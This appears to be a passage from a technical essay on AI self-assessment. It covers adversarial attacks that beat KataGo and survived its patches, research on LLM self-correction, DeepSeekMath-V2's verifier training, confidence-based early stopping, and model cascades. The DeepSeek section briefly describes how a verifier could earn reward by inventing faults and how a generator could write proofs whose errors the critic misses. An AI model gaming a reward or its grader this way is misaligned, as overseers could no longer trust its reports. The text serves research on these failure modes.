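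The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the attacker was still ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed. Against the unpatched version, the patched one won 456 games out of 1,000 without search and 461 with 2,048 visits, so the rule may have made it slightly weaker in ordinary play.

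They then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. This attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and doesn't defend it, so the attacker captures the ring and wins the game.

The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. The attacker still won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, though the researchers played only 50 games at each setting. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily.

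People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

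KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of a loss. It stayed above 99% for most of a typical losing game, then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before it consistently predicted a loss. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. Confidence can help in a few contests by making a rival back down, but KataGo's opponent had no reason to do so.

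A program can be badly wrong about positions like these and still be well calibrated on average. Suppose that dangerous rings appear in one of every 10,000 ordinary games, and that KataGo's estimate is off by 99 percentage points in those games. The flaw would add only about 0.01 percentage points to its average calibration error. Against an opponent that builds a ring in every game, the same flaw would affect every result.

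Increasing KataGo's search roughly 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits per move to ten million, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. At ten million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search probably helps so little because it relies on the same faulty network to judge the positions it reaches.

### Repairs that new attackers got around

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits per move.

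Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and added two of their own. One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether the weakness came from KataGo's type, which processes the board in small local patches. These are the results:

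| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 91% at 512 |
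| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from the last round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker trained from an early version | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 (the new program's visits) |

After 17 months of training on known examples, KataGo was still vulnerable. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that this training made it worse, because each figure comes from a different attacker. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more, but even 512 visits is far above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues treat as enough for superhuman play.

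The arms race made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, as the 4% figure shows. But the attacker from the last round still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter of the computing that went into the defence. The vision transformer's result is good evidence that KataGo's type of network isn't the sole cause of the weakness. It isn't a fair test of how robust a vision transformer could become, because this one had much less training than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots.

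They also describe a later hybrid of the two network types. It plays better than a KataGo-type network of similar size and resists ring positions better, but it is still vulnerable to them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the attack's win rate of more than 97%, but that rate was against the 2022 version of KataGo, which had no defense against the attack.

### Knowing about a weakness and curing it

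KataGo's early history suggests that a weakness becomes a competitive disadvantage once an opponent discovers it. Professionals and enthusiasts used the program for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited its blind spots. While nobody knew about them, they seem to have done KataGo no competitive harm. The losses began when an attacker found them, and they continued after December 2022, when the developer also knew about the ring attack but had no fix for it.

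Knowing about a weakness can lead to a fix. One rule stopped the passing trick completely, and Libratus added new bet sizes to its blueprint overnight. In both cases the developers could describe the fault in terms the program already used, such as a legal pass or a missing bet size, and they had a reliable way to correct it.

The ring weakness is also easy to explain to a person. A novice can learn to capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker closes in. KataGo cannot be given that instruction, because its evaluation of a position comes from the combined effect of millions of weights. Its developer can only train it on examples, and it learned to handle the rings in those examples without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues found that changing a ring's size, location or contents was enough to defeat KataGo again, although humans found the variants no harder to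 defend against.

Libratus also had an easier test than KataGo. Its opponents were four people who had 20 days and could learn about it only by playing against it. Nobody spent thousands of hours of computing training a program to beat a frozen copy of Libratus, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Its repairs were enough against those four players, but it may have had other weaknesses that they didn't find.

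A weakness that can't be fixed can still be worth detecting if the program can respond to it. In the contract experiment a model could decline a task, but a Go program has to move. It could search longer when a ring appears, which helps only a little, or avoid building rings. Either would require a warning that KataGo's win estimate doesn't provide. Wang and colleagues found a few signals deep inside the network that differed sharply between a position with a ring and an almost identical one with the ring broken. A developer might be able to build a warning system from these signals, but it would have to detect new variants of the attack better than KataGo does.

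Repairs can also weaken a program's normal play. KataGo's developer kept the share of special training games very small to prevent this, and the official versions continued to improve. In the arms race, Tseng and colleagues made 18% of the training games matches against an attacker and accepted some loss of strength. At 4,096 visits, the hardened program lost 66% of its games against the version it had started from.

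Whether that price is worth paying depends on who the opponents are. Suppose that a program meets attackers in some share q of its games, and that its other opponents are as strong as the unhardened KataGo. The unhardened version would win 50% of the ordinary games and 3% of those against its attacker. The hardened version would win 34% and, against the attacker from the last round, 41%. It does better overall when

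34(1 − q) + 41q > 50(1 − q) + 3q,

which means that attackers must make up more than about 30% of its opponents. If they know only the original ring attack, which the hardened version nearly always beats, the figure falls to about 15%.

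## Proof-writing models that grade their own work

A Go program has to commit to each move, but a model writing a mathematical proof can reread and correct its draft. This improves the proof only if the model can tell a sound draft from a flawed one. In 2023, researchers found that leading language models couldn't do this, and that reviewing their own answers usually made the answers worse. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade its own proofs, and the model reached gold-medal standard in two mathematical olympiads.

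### Why self-review failed in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model has only its own judgement to go on. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again in the light of that review. It went through this cycle up to twice. Most of the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The percentages of correct answers were:

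| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
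| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Except for GPT-3.5's, each figure is based on only 200 questions, so some of the smaller drops could be chance. But every score after review is lower than the initial score, and this held with two other wordings of the review instruction.

Whether a review helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and d the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. Accuracy rises only when c(1 − p) > dp, or

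c/d > p/(1 − p).

A more accurate model needs a much more reliable critic to gain from a review. To break even, GPT-3.5, at 75.9% accuracy, had to correct wrong answers at about three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. GPT-4, at 95.5%, had to do so at 21 times the rate. A more accurate model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 case study of six models, cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

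GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a correct answer into an incorrect one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same tests, but they had compared each answer with the answer key and let the model revise only the wrong ones. This sets d to zero, so accuracy can't fall. When Huang and colleagues used the same method, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The test has five options per question, so replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would have raised the score almost as much, to about 88%.

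Another reported gain came from a vague first instruction. In one writing task, a model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original instruction didn't clearly say to use them all. Coverage rose from 44% to 67% after a later review identified the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues stated the full requirement in the first instruction, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and reviewing it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

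When three copies of a model debated each GSM8K problem for two rounds, producing nine responses, they got 83.0% of the problems right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers used the same number of responses and no self-criticism, and got 88.2% right.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to find its own mistakes

Developers usually train models in mathematics by reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding correct final answers. That doesn't work for proofs, because they often have no final answer to check and because a model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way often called faulty proofs valid, so they trained a critic first.

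This critic, the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. If an expert gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as its output followed the required format.

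A verifier can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if it justifies the score with a fault that doesn't exist. Such criticism doesn't help anyone repair the proof. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second critic, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Experts again provided the training examples, this time by rating the verifier's reviews. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault lowered the reward.

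The average rating of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

The last step was to train the generator, the model that writes the proofs. It started from a copy of the verifier's weights. Even so, when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both parts of the response:

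R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score).

The verifier supplies the proof score, s. The self-assessment score is (1 − |s′ − s|) × m, where s′ is now the generator's grade for its own proof and m is the meta-verifier's rating of its written assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If m takes its highest value, 1, the possible rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator grades it 1 | Generator grades it 0.5 | Generator grades it 0 |
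|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Suppose the generator has written a proof with a fatal gap that it can't close. If it calls the proof correct, it gets no reward for either the proof or the assessment. If it grades the proof 0 and describes the gap accurately, it gets 0.24. A correct proof gets at least 0.76 however badly the generator assesses it, so the incentive to write one is still much stronger. When the generator can repair a gap, it gets the most reward by doing so and then reporting that the proof is sound.

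The reward encourages an accurate verdict but not an accurate probability. If the generator's proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, the generator maximizes its expected reward by grading the proof 1. Rewarding accurate statements of confidence requires a different formula.

A generator trained against a fixed critic might learn to write proofs whose errors the critic misses. To address this, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the generator's newest proofs. They collected many independent reviews of each proof and used meta-verification to filter out false alarms. If enough valid reviews agreed on the lowest score, they gave the proof that score, and if no review found a valid fault, they gave it a 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human grading.

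### Competition results and their cost

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It also solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Experts working with DeepSeek graded the proofs. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so some of the problems or solutions may have been in its training data.

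Results on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, show the model's limits more clearly. According to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, the model scored 99.0% on the basic half, the best result in the comparison, but 61.9% on the advanced half, where it came second.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of repeated self-review on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The model wrote a proof, graded it and revised it until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. Average proof quality rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. They ran this process 32 times per problem, for up to 256 attempts. The proof the model graded highest was significantly better than the average of the 32, so its grades also helped in choosing between finished proofs.

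DeepSeek's own verifier judged the quality of the proofs in this experiment. Since the generator had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier, a mathematician might see a smaller gain. Humans graded the contest results, but Shao and colleagues didn't enter a version of the model trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much of the success came from that reward.

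The contest results also took far more computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reviews of each, or 4,096 reviews in all. In every round it took the 64 best proofs and chose eight reviews of each, preferring those that reported faults. It then wrote a new proof for each chosen review, using the review and the proof it assessed. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds. A full run would produce about 8,000 proofs and, if each had 64 reviews, about half a million reviews for a single problem. A customer who pays by the token would have to pay for this computation, although the contests don't charge for it.

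The model's judgement was also useful on problems it didn't fully solve. Shao and colleagues report that it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. A user could then see which proofs still needed work.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The most obvious difference is in the critic. Huang and colleagues gave ordinary models a short instruction to look for problems, whereas DeepSeek trained its critic on expert grades, penalised it for inventing faults, and then trained the proof writer to assess its own work to the same standard. Other researchers have also moved from prompting to training. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes SCoRe, which uses RL to teach a model to revise over several turns, and S²R, which trains a model to check and correct itself.

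However, special training isn't always necessary. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a system that solved five of the six IMO problems using carefully written prompts for checking and revising. It worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, none of which had extra training for this. Choosing the best of 32 solutions from the same models gave only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. Prompts probably worked in 2025 partly because the models had improved a great deal since 2023. The task may matter too, since a critic checking a long proof can look for a specific faulty step.

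Untrained verifiers still make the kind of mistake that DeepSeek's meta-verifier was built to catch. In an example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model answered 54 to a counting problem whose answer is 48. The untrained verifier marked this as incorrect, but in its explanation it recalculated 54 and concluded that the answer was right. A system that only counts verdicts would score this as a success, but a model revising its work from that explanation would keep the wrong answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses meta-verification to catch such cases when testing and training verifiers.

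By 2026, systems built around a critic were working on research problems. Aletheia, which uses a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, has one component that writes proofs, another that checks them and a third that revises them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published.

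Research proofs are harder to check because they leave out what specialists take for granted. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a strict checking program on a valid proof by Aletheia, and the checker failed to approve it in any of three runs. The researchers then gave the checker an assumption the proof had left unstated and a sketch of the solution. It again raised a false alarm, because a formula in the proof differed from one it had found online, but this time it corrected itself. A model relying on such a checker without this help might have discarded a correct proof.

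A record of rejections can also make a system look more discerning than it is. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents searching for proofs together, describes a model that wrongly claimed to have solved a problem and shown that a known mathematical bound could be improved. Three models were assigned to review the proof. Two found real faults, but the third failed to respond because of a technical error, which the software recorded as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. The same error would have counted as a vote against a correct proof.

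### Checks that rarely change the answer

Models that reason at length before answering now check their work without being told to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this behaviour in four open models solving maths problems, using GPT-5 to label each step. Often a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, roughly half of these comments were rechecks of results it had already reached, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result. The models also commented on their reasoning most often on MATH500, which is easier than some of the other tests, so the comments weren't concentrated on problems where the models were likely to fail.

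A check that usually confirms the answer can still be worth making. Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck they detected by inserting a statement that no further checking was necessary. This shortened the solutions by 11% to 13% but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.6%, though it produced about 11% more correct answers per token.

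The researchers then tried to keep only the useful rechecks. They collected 10,000 past rechecks and labelled each by whether it had found an error. When a model began a new recheck, their program looked up the 30 most similar past ones and interrupted the model if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This saved about 8% to 9% of tokens on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. Results on individual tests ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.2, so the average gains may be noise. The abstract's saving of "up to 20.3%" comes from interrupting every recheck on MATH500, where the selective method saved 16.8%.

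In programming, a model can check its work by writing tests and running them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined how six models did this on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Since the models also differ in skill, the researchers changed the instructions and ran four of them again:

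| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the tests are useless, because the data are also compatible with a loss of about six percentage points for Kimi and DeepSeek. The models also didn't always follow the new instructions, and they could still run the tests that came with each project.

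The tests may have made so little difference because they contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check it against an expected result, so the model still had to judge whether the printed value was right. Tests can also be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counts a set of tests as correct if it reproduces the original bug and passes once the official repair is applied. Only 13% of the tests that models wrote without special guidance met this standard, and a more elaborate method raised the figure to between 23% and 46%. *REAgent* reports that even these imperfect tests can substantially improve repairs.

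## Using confidence to stop early or call a stronger model

Self-assessment slows a system down when it adds work to every answer, as many of the rechecks above did. But a system can also use its confidence to decide what work to skip. It can abandon a line of reasoning that is going badly, or answer easy questions itself and leave the hard ones to a larger, more expensive model. This is worthwhile if the savings outweigh the extra work of estimating confidence and the harm from any mistakes the estimate causes.

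### Cutting off weak lines of reasoning

Taking the most common of many independent answers beat debate between copies of a model on GSM8K, but it takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-8B solves about 68% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American school math contest, with one attempt at each. A majority vote raises that to 82% but takes 511 more attempts per problem. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which stops many of these attempts before they finish.

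DeepConf relies on the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. If P(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token, confidence at that point is the average over the top k tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ log P(j).

C is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give a C of about 3.1, while 40%, 30% and 30% give about 1.1. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so C adds almost no computation, whereas a written analysis of the model's uncertainty takes extra tokens. However, C can only rank attempts against each other, not give the probability that an attempt is right.

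Single tokens are noisy, so DeepConf averages C over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and can score an attempt by its lowest window. An average over the whole attempt would hide a drop in confidence at one step, which may be where the solution goes wrong. Fu and colleagues also tried scoring attempts by their last 2,048 tokens, which worked about as well, and by their first tenth, which made the vote slightly worse than no filtering. The early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore approaches, so confidence in them is a poor predictor of failure.

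In the offline version, the model finishes all 512 attempts, then DeepConf keeps the most confident 10% or 90% and weights their votes by confidence. This saves no tokens but can improve accuracy. With the best of several confidence measures, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. Across 23 combinations of model and test, keeping the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence in their last 2,048 tokens raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%.

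The online version saves tokens. For each problem, the model first completes 16 attempts, whose confidence scores determine a threshold. A strict threshold is one that only the top 10% of those attempts would pass, and a lenient threshold is one that the top 90% would pass. The model abandons any later attempt whose confidence falls below the threshold. It stops making new attempts when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 attempts.

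Here are the strict setting's results on four mathematics contests and GPQA Diamond. Each cell gives the accuracy of an ordinary vote over 512 attempts, the accuracy with DeepConf, and the change in tokens:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 92.5 (−78%) | 82.3 → 86.4 (−69%) | 93.3 → 93.3 (−70%) | 69.8 → 77.6 (−64%) | 72.5 → 71.7 (−65%) |
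| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 → 86.5 (−61%) | 82.5 → 78.1 (−53%) | 81.0 → 82.7 (−55%) | 60.0 → 62.7 (−46%) | 63.7 → 65.2 (−56%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 → 89.5 (−67%) | 80.1 → 80.2 (−53%) | 93.3 → 92.4 (−56%) | 63.4 → 64.5 (−44%) | 72.2 → 73.0 (−57%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7 → 95.7 (−80%) | 95.4 → 96.1 (−81%) | 87.1 → 87.8 (−74%) | 89.9 → 89.4 (−73%) | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 → 97.0 (−80%) | 97.1 → 97.9 (−85%) | 83.8 → 83.4 (−73%) | 92.8 → 92.0 (−76%) | – |

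Accuracy rose in 15 of the 23 settings and fell in seven. The two GPT-OSS models, which were already strong, gained no accuracy on average but used at most about a quarter of the tokens.

The largest loss was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 4.4 points. In the offline version of this test, accuracy was 79.5% when the filter kept the more confident half of the attempts and 77.9% when it kept only the top tenth. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the model is most confident in a wrong answer. The correct but less confident attempts might have won an ordinary vote, but the filter removes them. The remaining attempts then agree on the wrong answer, so the system stops early.

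The lenient setting never reduced accuracy by more than 0.9 points and saved between 17% and 59% of tokens. Much of that saving may come from stopping once the answers agree rather than from spotting weak attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B used 200 million tokens for the full vote. Abandoning low-confidence attempts reduced this only to 194 million, while also stopping once the answers agreed reduced it to 88 million. An ordinary vote could use the same stopping rule, so comparing DeepConf with a fixed 512 attempts exaggerates the benefit of watching token probabilities. In the strict setting, abandoning attempts saved more, reducing the total to 140 million, and the agreement rule then reduced it to 66 million.

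DeepConf also saves tokens only in comparison with voting. Even after it cut token use by 85% on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used about 78 times as many tokens as a single attempt, and scored 97.9% instead of the single attempt's 91.8%. A customer who wants one quick answer gets no benefit, because DeepConf's 16 initial attempts already use more tokens than that answer would.

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found smaller effects with 128 attempts per question. Filters like DeepConf's hardly changed the result of the vote, except that keeping only the top 10% of attempts made it worse. That cutoff leaves about 13 votes instead of 51, so the worse result may reflect the smaller number of attempts and not a fault in the confidence signal.

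### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

In a cascade, a small model tries every question first. If it is confident enough, its answer stands, and otherwise the question goes to a larger model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, write the average cost per question as

small model's cost + (share passed on × large model's cost).

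Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per question, the large one costs 10, and the small model keeps 70% of questions. The average cost is then 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per question, compared with 10 for sending everything to the large model. The cascade is cheaper as long as the small model keeps more than a tenth of the questions.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose that 70 of every 100 questions are easy and 30 are hard. The small model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones, and the large model gets 96% and 80%. Different ways of dividing the work give these averages:

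| Who answers | Questions passed on | Errors per 100 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0 | 21.5 | 1 |
| Large model alone | – | 8.8 | 10 |
| Cascade that passes on the hard questions | 30 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Cascade that passes on 30 questions at random | 30 | 17.7 | 4 |
| Overconfident cascade that keeps half the hard questions | 15 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Underconfident cascade that also passes on half the easy ones | 65 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

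Overconfidence makes the cascade cheaper but less accurate. The overconfident cascade costs 150 units less per 100 questions than one that passes exactly the hard questions to the large model, but it makes six more errors. That trade is good only if an error costs less than 25 units. The underconfident cascade wastes money, spending 350 extra units to avoid about a third of an error. If it passed every question to the large model, it would cost 11 units per question, more than using the large model alone.

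The threshold should also depend on how well the large model would do. If a question is equally hard for both models, passing it to the large one wastes money. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the decision on the expected performance gap between the two models.

One method first calibrates the confidence of a small model and a large model on questions with known answers. It sorts these questions into equal-sized groups by the small model's confidence, then subtracts the small model's average confidence in each group from the large model's. The groups with the smallest gaps are assigned to the small model, and the operator chooses how many. The small model answers every new question first, and its confidence determines the question's group. If that group isn't assigned to the small model, the large model answers instead. Neither model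 needs further training.

Hao and colleagues tested this with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on five tests of coding, mathematics, science and general knowledge. They measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the cascade closed, averaged over every split of the work from using only the small model to using only the large one. Random routing scores 0.5. The cascade scored 0.70 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 0.69 on short Python problems and 0.75 on the mathematics test GSM8K. It also beat a router trained to predict which model would give the better answer.

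Calibrated confidence worked better than raw confidence on all five tests. Calibration doesn't change how a model ranks its own answers, but the method compares two models, and a difference between their confidences means little unless 80% from one is equivalent to 80% from the other. Calibration was still far from perfect, reducing the small model's expected calibration error on MMLU from 0.18 to 0.09.

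A cascade can also be more accurate than either of its models. Hao and colleagues combined two image classifiers that were each about 82% accurate, and the pair reached 90% with the best division of work between them. Self-assessment raised accuracy because the two models made different mistakes and their confidence helped show which one to trust.

Zhang and colleagues found that calling a large model only when a small one lacked confidence reduced calls by a larger percentage than it reduced cost. They paired Ministral-3-8B with Gemma-4-26B and counted their costs as 8 and 26 units per question. The small model answered alone if its calibrated confidence was at least as high as the large model's average accuracy. Across six multiple-choice tests, this avoided about 47% of calls to the large model, but the small model had to run on every question, so average cost fell only 16%, from 26 units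 to about 21.7. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the cost saving was 6%.

The cascade was still at least as accurate as the large model on five of the six tests, and almost as accurate on the other. When it passed a question to the large model, it could combine both models' answers instead of discarding the small model's. It did so only if past results showed that trusting the small model when it was more confident than the large one fixed more errors than it introduced.

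Zhang and colleagues also prove how far calibration errors can lower the quality of the answers a cascade accepts. If the threshold is τ, the average calibration error is ε, and the small model keeps a share q of the questions, its accuracy on those questions is at least

τ − ε/q.

With a confidence threshold of 90% and a calibration error of 3 points, a small model that keeps 60% of questions will get at least 85% of those questions right. If the calibration error is 9 points, the guarantee falls to 75%. Without calibration there is no useful guarantee, because a model could report complete confidence on every question and always be wrong.

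### When the small model misjudges itself

A cascade depends on the weaker model's self-assessment, which is often less accurate than a stronger model's. Suvarna and colleagues measured this on command-line tasks with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the two small models scored 0.30 and 0.40. Each small model would have scored better, about 0.25, by stating its average success rate for every task.

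The models' predictions for individual tasks were sometimes useful. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and solved it in one of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 solved it in 29. A cascade with almost any sensible threshold would have passed that task to the stronger model. But a cascade with a threshold of 88% or lower would have kept the task on which Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and always failed.

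A confidence signal can also separate good answers from bad ones and still be hard to use for controlling what a system does next. Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a self-check that takes very little compute. After the model answered a trivia question, they asked it whether the answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next token. If confidence was below a threshold, the system looked up relevant documents and answered again. This is the same decision as in a cascade, with a search in place of the larger model.

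The standard version of Qwen3-4B, whose training ended with reinforcement learning, nearly always had either very high or very low confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for searching from 10% to 90% increased its searches only from 25% to 31% of questions, so an operator had little control over how often it searched. After further training on examples that included self-evaluations, the same change increased searches from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 70%, this version searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching on all of them. The two versions had similar gains when both searched on about a fifth of questions, so the main benefit of the extra training was control over the trade-off between accuracy and the number of searches.

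Thresholds set on familiar questions can fail on unfamiliar ones. When Hao and colleagues distorted their test images, their cascade's score fell from 0.80 to 0.64 with heavy noise, 0.60 with heavy motion blur and 0.54 with heavy fog. The fog score is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random routing, though they describe all three as well above it. Xie and colleagues also warn that confidence may be unreliable on questions unlike those in training. Operators of a deployed cascade therefore need to check the answers the small model kept regularly, because they will never see the small model's confident mistakes if they review only the questions it passed on.

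### Models that choose how long to reason

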